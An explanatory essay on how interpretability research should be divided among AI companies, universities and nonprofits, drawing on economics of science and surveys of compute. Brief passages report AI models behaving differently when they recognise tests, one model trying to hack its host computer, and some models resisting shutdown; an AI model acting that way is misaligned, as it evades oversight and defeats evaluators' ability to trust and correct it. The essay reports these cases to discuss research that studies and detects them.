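# Who should do which interpretability research: AI companies, universities and nonprofits

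## Background: two aims of interpretability and three kinds of institution

Interpretability is research that explains what an AI model does, mainly by examining the computations inside it. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model but don't write its behaviour directly, so the people who run a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) mostly cannot say why it answers as it does. Some interpretability researchers want to explain models completely. Others want tools that help with safety problems on current models, even if those tools explain the model only partly or not at all. AI companies, universities and nonprofits all employ such researchers, but the computers, models and deadlines they work with are very different.

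### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets its *parameters*, also called weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The largest models have trillions of them. The *activations* are the intermediate results at each stage of the calculation, and they change with every input.

Anyone who can read both has *white-box access*. Someone who can see only the model's inputs and outputs, such as a chat user, has *black-box access*. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, which gives everyone white-box access. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that make the leading ones mostly keep their parameters private.

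The simplest white-box tool is the *probe*, a small test that detects a concept in the activations. *The Story So Far* (2026), a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a toy network of three neurons, each contributing one number to the activations. Researchers feed the network texts about cats, average the activations and get, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). That list is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. To score how far new activations point the same way, the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) score 0.665 and activations of (0, 0.9, 0.1) score 0.035, so the first text is probably the one about cats. The probe doesn't show how the network uses the information, and its accuracy is limited by the texts that went into the average.

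A *steering vector* is the same sort of direction, which researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change what the model does. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a case from Anthropic. The company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted that "this is a test" direction, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. (The direction might have contained something misaligned of its own, which would spoil the reading. Nanda and colleagues doubt it, but they count it as a thing to check.)

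Single neurons rarely stand for single concepts. A network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by using them in combination. In the blog guide's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the first network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, from which it must be able to reconstruct the activations. Ideally, each entry matches one concept. In one early SAE, for a model with 512 neurons, an entry seemed to stand for God. Researchers later found that such an entry might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and that different teams got different lists from the same model.

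Probes and SAEs concern what the activations contain, while circuits concern how the network computes. A *circuit* is a group of components that together reproduce the model's performance on one narrow task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a standard example, in which a language model predicts "B" after the text "ABABA". Certain attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, locate an earlier "A", and others pick up whatever followed it. The paper notes that a complete account of the path from input to output would also need to explain how the model identifies a repeating two-letter pattern in the first place, and how it gets from the earlier "B" to the prediction.

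### Full explanation and useful tools

*Ambitious reverse engineering* tries to explain a neural network's mechanisms completely, or nearly so, in terms people can check. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a personal statement by a researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons to try. First, Gao thinks that understanding mechanisms would help diagnose faults, especially where outward behaviour cannot settle whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer at once how many assumptions were wrong, whereas printing out values reveals only a few at a time. Second, understanding could make safety methods more durable, because future systems will probably look very different from present ones, and a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

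The blog guide describes an episode that gives this some support. Anthropic used an SAE to investigate why its model Claude Mythos had tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found entries for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking those entries made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of the reasoning that held it back. This is one anecdote, though, and the researchers learned the answer by trying the intervention, without a complete theory.

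Complete explanation still seems far off. In 2022 researchers accounted for one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left a whole class of other components unexplained. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but Gao notes that the team did this by training new models designed to be legible, not by explaining existing ones. Gao also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation the team can devise. Some sceptics doubt that complete explanation is possible at all. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that there may be no account of a terabyte-sized model short enough for a human to grasp.

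*Pragmatic interpretability* is work that researchers judge by whether it helps with a concrete safety task on current models, whatever the method. The task is usually a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for a goal concerning future models. For example, getting Sonnet 4.5 to stop behaving differently when tested stands in for doing so with a far more capable successor. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking a proxy by asking whether success at it would convince you that you had made progress on the real goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would score well on a benchmark but miss a strategic liar. The Sonnet case is their favourite illustration of the approach because researchers had at most a rough idea of what was happening in the model, and because SAEs, on which the field had spent enormous effort, did not beat a vector derived from one pair of prompts.

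In an appendix, they sort research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. The table below gives their name for each category and an example.

| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability (tracing a circuit) | Model internals (steering Sonnet 4.5; a probe that flags misuse) |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability (reading a model's written reasoning) | Standard machine learning (retraining on better data) |

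The DeepMind team used to work only in the top left cell and now works in every cell except the bottom right. All ambitious reverse engineering falls in the top left cell, but so does explaining one odd behaviour with a handful of SAE entries. The table therefore does not separate the two aims, which differ in how complete an explanation has to be before the researcher is satisfied.

Plenty of work falls between the two aims. Gao's small legible models are near the ambitious end. Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Gao also counts as ambitious, gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. In other exercises, closer to the pragmatic end, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it, which is both a proxy task and a test of understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to models designed from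 the start to be interpretable as a case that blurs the boundary. One commenter under Gao's post argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model, and asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if "full understanding" shrinks to good but fallible answers to particular questions. Nanda and colleagues would be delighted with a reverse-engineering method that verifiably outperformed other methods on an important proxy task.

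The two camps differ mainly in how long they are willing to wait for results. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. In their comparison of research programmes, Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic work as short-term in its impact and easy to scale to large models. They rate ambitious work as long-term and hard to scale, but more robust against a model that deceives its examiners. These ratings are the survey's judgements, not measurements. If they are roughly right, it matters a good deal which institutions can wait for long-term results.

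### Companies, universities, nonprofits and the forms between

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, which can study models before they are released. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, academics who work on language were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn by 2016 and held the first workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers, and the community that formed around it has often reinvented the academics' methods. Among the nonprofits, METR and Transluce examine AI companies' systems from outside, while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trains models and releases the data and code along with the parameters.

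Several arrangements fit none of these headings. Goodfire is a public-benefit startup, a company whose charter sets a social purpose beside profit. In *on optimism for interpretability*, it commits to building frontier systems that people can understand. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used its open training materials to trace a model's unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. Governments also do interpretability research. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Ayonrinde wrote at the UK AI Security Institute, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what should count as an explanation of a network. Ayonrinde also led a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which links outside researchers to a company team. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the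 project produced a better tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers, with code that anyone can use for free.

Outsiders can also work inside a company temporarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Transluce and the safety group Apollo Research as independent assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives six weeks as the length of its staff's stay on site. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the scheme but judged that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

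Five dimensions cover most of what distinguishes these institutions. The entries below are first impressions, for the evidence to test.

| | AI companies | Universities | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | By far the most | Little, and unevenly spread | Little to moderate, depending on donors |
| **Model access** | White-box, to their own models | White-box to open-weight models, black-box to the rest | As for universities, plus occasional invitations inside |
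| **Time horizon** | Months, tied to model releases | Years | The length of a grant |
| **Openness** | Selective | High, since careers depend on publishing | High, except under access agreements |
| **Incentives** | Profit, competition, the safety of their own products | Novel papers, students' careers | Mission, donors, good terms with the companies they study |

Some cells in the table already look doubtful. Company researchers have superb access, but only to their own company's models. When another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted being shut down after a fix that had worked on Google's Gemini, Nanda and colleagues could not investigate, because Google DeepMind has no more access to those models than anyone else outside OpenAI. Compute may also matter less than the table suggests. Simple methods such as prompting and probing tend to need little of it, and according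 to Barez and colleagues the results of ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings. A university can afford a small model but usually cannot get a frontier model's training data or the transcripts of its training. Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the success of Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic to being among the first to examine such material.

The companies' record on openness is mixed. Anthropic cut passages from the public version of its safety roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property, but it lets its fellows publish their code. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed direction because they needed to look useful to Google. Academic incentives can discourage rigor. A paper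 with a more rigorous circuit may look no more impressive than an earlier, sloppier one, and Gao complains that nobody wants to write it.

Startups complicate the last row further. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026) is about Goodfire, which Anthropic had already backed and OpenAI has since taken on as an independent assessor.

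The difference between the two aims matters because not every institution pursues both. Google DeepMind's team has turned toward pragmatic work, and Anthropic's did the same in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced Anthropic's change, with a preference for research that is useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The group still pursuing full understanding is small. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of AI safety research, estimates it at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers across companies, universities and independent groups. Barez and colleagues call the division of resources among research programmes an open, non-technical challenge. Which institutions should attempt full understanding, given what each would have to give up, and how much of the field's effort should go to it?

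## What economic theory says about dividing research

Economists divide work by comparing what each institution would give up to do it, which they call the *opportunity cost*. In an invented example, a company's interpretability team can produce 10 useful tools or 4 reverse-engineering results in a year, and a university group can produce 2 of either. For each reverse-engineering result, the company gives up 2.5 tools that it could have built in the same time, while the university gives up only one. The university's opportunity cost is lower, so it has the *comparative advantage* in reverse engineering, even though the company is better at both kinds of work.

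If the company and the university each split the year evenly between building tools and reverse engineering, together they produce 6 tools and 3 reverse-engineering results. If the university spends the whole year on reverse engineering, it produces 2 results. The company can then produce the third in a quarter of the year and build 7.5 tools in the rest.

Now suppose that reverse engineering needs so much computing power that the university can produce only 0.2 results a year. It then gives up 10 tools for each result, while the company still gives up 2.5, so the comparative advantage in reverse engineering shifts to the company. In the table below, the company always produces any reverse-engineering results still needed before it builds tools.

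| University's capacity for reverse engineering | Division of work | Tools | Reverse-engineering results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | Both split their time evenly | 6 | 3 |
| 2 a year | University only reverse-engineers | 7.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 a year | Both split their time evenly | 6 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 a year | University only reverse-engineers | 5.25 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 a year | University only builds tools | 6.75 | 2.1 |

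The switch comes at 0.8 results a year, a fifth of what the company could produce, because the university also builds tools at a fifth of the company's rate. The division of work depends only on where the university lags less. A large gap in compute therefore rules universities out of ambitious work only if it hurts them more there than in the alternatives.

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo (1817) made this kind of argument about England and Portugal, which could each produce both cloth and wine. The two countries trade, so each has a reason to specialise, but a university that gives its results away gets no tools in return and has no such reason unless a funder provides one. Ricardo also assumed that workers and capital mostly stay in their own country. If the university group could join the company and become as productive as the company's own team, its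 yearly output would rise from 2 tools or 2 results to 10 tools or 4 results, a bigger gain than specialisation offers. The case for leaving research in universities therefore depends on researchers having some advantage there that they would lose by moving. The arithmetic also doesn't show how many reverse-engineering results the field should want.

### Why companies underinvest in basic research

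Markets would settle that last question if a company could collect the full value of what it discovered. Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why it can't, and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons.

Research is risky, and fully insuring researchers against failure would weaken their motive to succeed. A large company can partly insure itself by running many small projects. Knowledge is also hard to own. Buyers can't tell what a finding is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they don't need to pay. Using a finding in a product reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Reusing a finding costs almost nothing, so society would benefit most if everyone could use it for free, but then selling findings would bring in no money to fund research.

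These problems are worst for basic research, which is used mainly in other research. Its value is the hardest to predict, and a company can profit from it only by keeping it from others, which slows everyone's research. Arrow concluded that the government or some other body not guided by profit and loss would have to fund it.

That leaves open who should do the work, since a government can pay companies too. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls that his 1959 paper favoured universities because their researchers' motives and their accepted mission both encourage open publication. He still agrees with most of the paper, but he had wrongly assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. He also now thinks it is a mistake to explain universities only as a remedy for market failure, because that explains little about what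 universities are good at.

Companies still pay for some basic research. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises reasons collected by the economist Nathan Rosenberg. A company may need to take part in a research community to follow that community's work. Its scientists may have their own aims. In markets with a single dominant buyer, such as a government, a company can use basic research to advertise its competence.

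The Nelson and Arrow argument implies that companies will underinvest most in general interpretability knowledge, whether it is a theory of how networks represent concepts or a simple trick, and least in knowledge about their own products. A complete explanation of one company's private model would be of limited use to rivals, who don't have the model. If a simple steering method works on any model, every competitor can use it once someone describes it. This division between general and product-specific knowledge differs from the one between ambitious and pragmatic work.

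### Two ways of rewarding researchers

Anyone who pays for research that anybody may use also has to tell good work from idleness. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David made this problem central to a 1994 article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Toward a new economics of science*, they start from the fact that outsiders find scientific work very costly to monitor. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, describes academic science's solution. A funder can check that scientists turn up at the laboratory and give their lectures, but beyond that has to reward results. Scientists get a fixed salary, often tied to teaching, which protects them when an uncertain project fails. In addition, reputation, promotion, prizes and better access to resources go to whoever is first with a finding that other scientists judge important. Scientists can't claim to be first without disclosing the finding,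 so ambitious scientists have a reason to publish.

Proprietary research earns a return because its owner controls the results, through secrecy or exclusive rights. David thinks open science is better at adding to reliable knowledge, proprietary research is better at making money from it, and neither can do well for long without the other. Academics get credit from other scientists, so they have reason to choose problems whose solutions help other researchers, while a company would choose problems whose solutions improve a product.

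Rewarding scientists for being first has drawbacks. Scientists who are racing each other may withhold data, even though who makes a discovery matters little to society. David compares research with mining. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, but a second paper reporting the same result brings its author little reward, even though it helps show whether the result is reliable.

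This is a problem for any plan that simply leaves ambitious reverse engineering to universities. Much of that work is checking that an explanation is complete, and a more rigorous account of a known circuit is close to being a second paper on the same result. Gao's complaint that nobody wants to write such a paper is what the theory would predict. A funder who wanted universities to do this work would probably have to pay specifically for the checking.

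### Freedom to choose against the power to direct

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give a different reason for universities, based on who decides what a scientist works on. They assume that companies can fully own ideas at every stage, which removes most of Arrow's difficulty, and still find that early work can belong in a university.

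A line of research has several stages and pays an amount *V* only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist studies the idea so far, then chooses between practical work, which advances the line with probability *p*, and an alternative that may be more fun or more prestigious but doesn't advance it. Once scientists have seen the idea, they prefer the practical work with probability α, but neither they nor their employer can know this preference in advance.

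A university promises to let scientists choose their work. It can therefore hire them at a wage *R*, which is what they could earn in another profession, but the stage succeeds with a probability of only α*p*. A company can't credibly make the same promise, because once it has hired scientists it gains by ordering them to do the practical work. A scientist at a company has a 1 − α chance of having to do less attractive work, and loses satisfaction worth *z* when that happens. Scientists therefore ask a company for *R* + (1 − α)*z*, and the stage succeeds with the full probability *p*.

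Let Πᵢ₊₁ stand for what the line is worth once stage *i* has succeeded. The expected payoff of doing stage *i* is then:

- in a company, *p*Πᵢ₊₁ − *R* − (1 − α)*z*
- in a university, α*p*Πᵢ₊₁ − *R*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the company does better if and only if

*p*Πᵢ₊₁ > *z*

The α drops out because the power to direct matters only when the scientist would otherwise have worked on something else. In that case the company gains *p*Πᵢ₊₁ in expected progress, at a cost of *z*. Πᵢ₊₁ is smaller for earlier stages, since more stages that might fail and more wages lie between them and *V*. If the line is long enough, *p*Πᵢ₊₁ is less than *z* for the earliest stages, and those stages belong in a university.

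An example with invented numbers shows the switch. Suppose *V* is 100, there are three stages, *p* and α are both one half, *R* is 1 and *z* is 10. A university scientist then costs 1 and a company scientist costs 6.

| Stage | Value of the line if the stage succeeds | That value times *p* | Payoff in a company | Payoff in a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 100 | 50 | 44 | 24 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
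| 1 (first) | 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Each row takes its starting value from the better payoff in the row above. At stage 1 the product is 8, which is less than *z*, so the university does better, even though a company could still make a profit of 2. If the university sold the idea as soon as any company would pay for it, the line of research would leave the university too early.

In this simple version, though, selling early raises the chance that the whole line succeeds from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8, because directed scientists never switch to other work. The only harm is that the wage bill is too high for the benefit. Someone who badly wants the result and has money might reasonably prefer the company.

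The harm is greater when an employer can choose how many scientists to hire. Aghion and colleagues give an example of a research line with eight stages. The line succeeds 7.8% of the time if the first three stages are done in a university, which is the best arrangement, and 4.4% of the time if a company takes over after the first. Because of the wages it must pay, the company would hire only about two scientists for the second stage, giving it a 20% chance of completing that stage, compared with 50% in the university. The 50% figure rests on the extreme assumption that academic scientists cost nothing and the university can hire as many as it likes.

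For evidence of the wage gap, Aghion and colleagues rely on Stern's study of new biology PhDs who held several job offers at once, which put the gap at roughly 20–30% of salary. They point out that the method misses scientists who would never consider a company job. *The Price of Silence*, a study of what scientists want in return for giving up publication, found that the required premium varies a good deal. Scientists who value publishing as a way to advance knowledge ask for more than those who value it mainly because it helps them get jobs. More able and better-trained scientists also ask for more, which suggests that open institutions can save the most on the salaries of the people they would most like to hire.

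One extension of the model resembles the choice between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Suppose a company owns an idea that could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff, or to a basic project five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one at academic wages but lose money at company wages. In that case the company puts all its scientists on the applied project, while university scientists, following their own interests, would make some progress on both. Scientists who wander from a project might also open up new lines of research. The company then does better than the university only when *p*Πᵢ₊₁ exceeds *z* plus the expected value of those new lines, so the work should stay in the university longer.

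Real companies leave some researchers alone, and another extension of the model allows for this. A manager must spend effort to learn enough about a project to direct it, which is more worthwhile when the payoff is near. Company researchers would therefore have the most freedom early on and lose it as their work becomes useful. Anthropic's recent turn towards research with quicker payoffs fits that pattern, but one case can't test it, and a team might make the same change for scientific reasons. In the model, the scientist accepts a wage before knowing how closely the manager will supervise, so even a permissive company can't commit to staying permissive.

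### How well the assumptions fit interpretability

The economic model assumes that wages are the only cost and that a scientist doing practical work is as likely to succeed in a university as in a company. The second assumption is the most doubtful one for research on large AI models, because a university scientist may lack the computing power or access to the model. In the three-stage example, where the company's chance of success is 0.5, the university is the better place for stage 1 only if its own chance, *q*, is above 0.375. Below that, the company is the better place for every stage. As with comparative advantage, the answer depends on how much a lack of compute and access hurts the particular kind of work, and it may hurt studies of small models very little.

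Access is an unusual problem here because the object of study is a company's product. Biologists faced a similar problem with genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s, agreements made by the US National Institutes of Health lowered the cost to academics of getting certain strains. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that the change brought in new researchers and more varied lines of research, without reducing the number of new engineered mice that scientists created. The paper compared research that built on the affected mice with research on mice outside the agreements, before and after the change, so a general boom in mouse genetics can't easily explain the difference.

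This is decent evidence that restricted access narrows the range of research in a field, but it applies only partly to AI. A frontier model is its owner's main source of income, and opening it could cost the company far more than the mouse agreements cost anyone. The finding that openness didn't discourage people from making new mice may therefore not hold for frontier models.

Ownership also gives a company a stake in what the research finds, because an explanation showing that a model is safe helps to sell it, while one showing that it is deceptive makes it harder to sell. Neither Arrow nor Aghion and colleagues deal with this, because in their accounts a discovery is either useful or not. In Aghion and colleagues' model, it is never best for a university to take over a line of research from a company. But checking a company's claims about its own model comes at the very end of the line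 of research, and there is an obvious case for having someone else do it.

In his retrospective, Nelson gives up a further assumption of the staged line, that basic understanding comes before useful products. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a company laboratory, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. The puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson adds that doctors use effective drugs without anyone fully understanding how they work, and that much of what people call basic research starts from practical problems.

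Interpretability has looked similar so far. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked even though the researchers had at most a rough idea of what was going on inside the model. If tools can come before explanations, pragmatic work is not simply the late stage of ambitious work, and a company that builds tools may also find the best puzzles. Universities would be a natural place to study those puzzles, if the company publishes enough for them to do so.

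Aghion and colleagues also assume an unlimited supply of potential scientists, but few researchers do ambitious reverse engineering. A company that hires one may well be taking that person from a university, so the benefit of the hire has to be weighed against the work they would have done there. Movement between employers also has a benefit, because it is one of the ways Arrow expected knowledge to spread. Universities are therefore more valuable than their papers alone would make them, because they train people whom the companies later hire. According to AcaWiki's summary, Dasgupta and David warned that even small changes, such as cutting the number of PhD students, could do unexpected harm.

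It also isn't clear that researchers give up freedom by joining an AI company. Someone who most wants to study how frontier models are trained can do so only where such models exist. For that person *z* may be close to zero, and the argument for universities largely disappears. The argument remains strong for a researcher who wants to spend five years on a small network that no customer will use.

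Finally, the company in the model cares only about money, but AI companies may want their systems to be safe for reasons other than profit. Suppose that in the three-stage example society gains the full 100 but the company can collect only 20. A purely commercial company would take on only the last stage, because at stage 2 it would expect to earn less than it paid in wages. With universities doing the first two stages, the whole line would be worth 1.5 to society. A company that also counted the other 80 as a benefit would take on stage 2, and the line would be worth 3. Unlike a university, such a company could tell its scientists what to work on, and it could choose the most useful safety work as readily as the most profitable work.

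This depends on the company continuing to care about safety, and Benton thinks competition weakens that motive. A company cannot commit itself to keep caring, just as it cannot commit itself to leave its scientists alone.

Aghion and colleagues suspect that academic freedom rests on nonprofit status, because administrators whose pay doesn't depend on profit have little reason to supervise closely. But many nonprofits outside universities have a mission, a director and a donor who wants results before the grant ends, so they direct their researchers much as a company does, though towards a different goal. That should make them good at focused safety work whose benefits no company can collect, but it gives them no special advantage in research that needs years of freedom, unless a donor is willing to promise that freedom.

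## Surveys of compute and model access

Both economic arguments depend on how much more a shortage of compute and access hurts universities in one kind of interpretability than in another. No survey measures this directly, so the answer has to come from combining researchers' counts of papers, chips and the models people choose to study.

### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. They ranked the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored under 40%, and this continued after much better open-weight models came out.

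They suspected that hardware and engineering were partly to blame. A model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of memory on GPUs, the chips that train and run neural networks, so a researcher needs many GPUs in several machines just to load it. They may be right, but the paper also introduces software to get around this obstacle, and the count doesn't show whether researchers were unable to run larger models or didn't want to. Anyone tracing a complete circuit has good reason to pick a small model. Gao's team at OpenAI has plenty of GPUs and still chooses to train small models. The count also doesn't separate companies from universities.

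The earlier count of models is also out of date. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 alone, after 3.7-fold growth. The closest thing to a newer count of models is in *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of what language models know about syntax. Google's BERT (2018) and its variants account for 58% of the results there, and the four most studied models for 62%. The reviewed papers go back to BERT's early days and peak in 2022, so these percentages describe the accumulated literature better than current work. The reviewers attribute BERT's popularity to its early release, good performance and suitability for many questions, and do not list a shortage of compute among the reasons.

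*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines why language models miscount the letters in words. It covers models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and used a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. A modestly equipped university group can run this sort of experiment, though one example doesn't show what the average study needs.

### Who writes the papers

Companies build most of the important models, while universities write most of the papers. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, when one group that tracks such models found none from academia. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, sorted about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) by the senior author's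 employer. Academics led 4,851 and company researchers 1,425. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that companies dominated the early ranking of institutions by number of language model papers, but universities had overtaken them by 2024.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five AI companies and six leading US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. The universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Citations partly reflect a company's fame, and six elite universities don't represent academia as a whole. Two other findings are more relevant to who should do what: the companies and universities wrote surprisingly few papers together,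 and publication seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

Unlike these counts, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) separates interpretability from other safety research, though only for companies. It covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability made up 24% of them, second to improving human feedback at 39%. According to one passage, Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but the paper elsewhere lists 19 in the category, so Anthropic's share could be between 63% and 74%.

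Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each kind of safety research. For interpretability they found no strong commercial motive:

- **Reputation.** Few customers would notice progress, though good interpretability work helps to recruit technical staff.
- **Regulation.** A company that understands its models could cope better with rules requiring explanations. It might also worry that progress would bring burdensome rules sooner.
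- **Usefulness.** Understanding models should help to improve them, but nobody can say in advance which improvements will follow.

Nelson and Arrow expected companies to neglect research with such indirect gains, yet Anthropic invested heavily in it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its output better than corporate incentives do. If so, most of the interpretability research published by companies depended on Anthropic's convictions, and its change of priorities in December 2026 matters more than a change at one laboratory normally would.

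Delaney and colleagues' sample leaves out unpublished work and anything a company shared in a form other than a paper, which matters because interpretability researchers put out many informal updates. Companies probably keep less interpretability work secret than other safety work, since Delaney and colleagues consider it relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike methods for resisting attacks. They also don't separate ambitious reverse engineering from pragmatic work. In a footnote, they suggest that academia might suit mechanistic interpretability particularly well, because developing better techniques doesn't require the largest models and the results are publishable. They can't test this with their data, because they collected no academic papers.

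### What academics can run

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing they had (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. The sample was small and far from random, since the researchers recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. About 60% of respondents were PhD students. Allen and Taufer were still citing the same figures in November 2026.

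Of the respondents, 57% used their GPUs to analyse models. Only 17% trained models of under a billion parameters from scratch, but more of them could have. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academic hardware would need to train Pythia, a family of open models that interpretability researchers often study. They timed a few training steps on each set-up, tried many ways to speed them up, and extrapolated from the fastest result. The table gives their estimates for the A100, a common data-centre GPU.

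| Pythia model | Four A100s | Eight A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 3 days | 2 days |
| 410 million | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 9 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 35 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 77 days |

A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 at the time. A university group that owns one can train a billion-parameter model in under three weeks, so it can run experiments that compare several versions of a small model, each trained slightly differently. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once takes most of the academic year.

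It's harder to say how far ahead companies are in the research they publish. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers in their collection used a median of four GPUs, and that computing power was not strongly related to whether a paper came from academia or industry. But in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that papers with an industry author had 84.8% more computing capacity than others from the same year and venue on similar topics. They studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, from 2020 to 2025, and calculated capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the speed of the chip.

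The two results differ less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues compared papers on similar topics and counted any industry author, whereas Hao and colleagues went by the senior author alone. Both studies had incomplete data. Only 38.5% of the papers in the newer study gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, and where they could compare an author's answer with the paper, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

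Even a gap of 84.8% is small compared with the difference in how much compute the institutions own. One likely reason is that companies use their largest clusters for products and don't write those runs up for conferences. The bigger problem is that published papers only describe experiments that someone had enough compute to run. A student who drops an idea for lack of GPUs doesn't appear in either dataset, so similar numbers of GPUs in published work don't show that compute is unimportant.

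Among papers that get written, those with more computing capacity get few extra citations. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capacity had at least 84% of the reported total but at most 32% of the citations. Chen and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in capacity is associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking within its topic and year. This is a correlation across all of language processing, and interpretability may differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that universities need anything like a company's budget to do work that other researchers use.

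Universities also differ widely in resources. According to Allen and Taufer, research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Public computing only partly narrows the gap. A pilot of the US government's National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a permanent operations centre. But from 2014 to 2023 the most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on national systems. A plan that assigns research to universities in general may therefore reach only a few dozen of them.

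### Sharing one copy of a large model

Even with free computing time, each research group has to load a large model, spread it over several machines and keep it running. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, does this work for researchers by keeping a model loaded and letting many of them experiment on the same copy.

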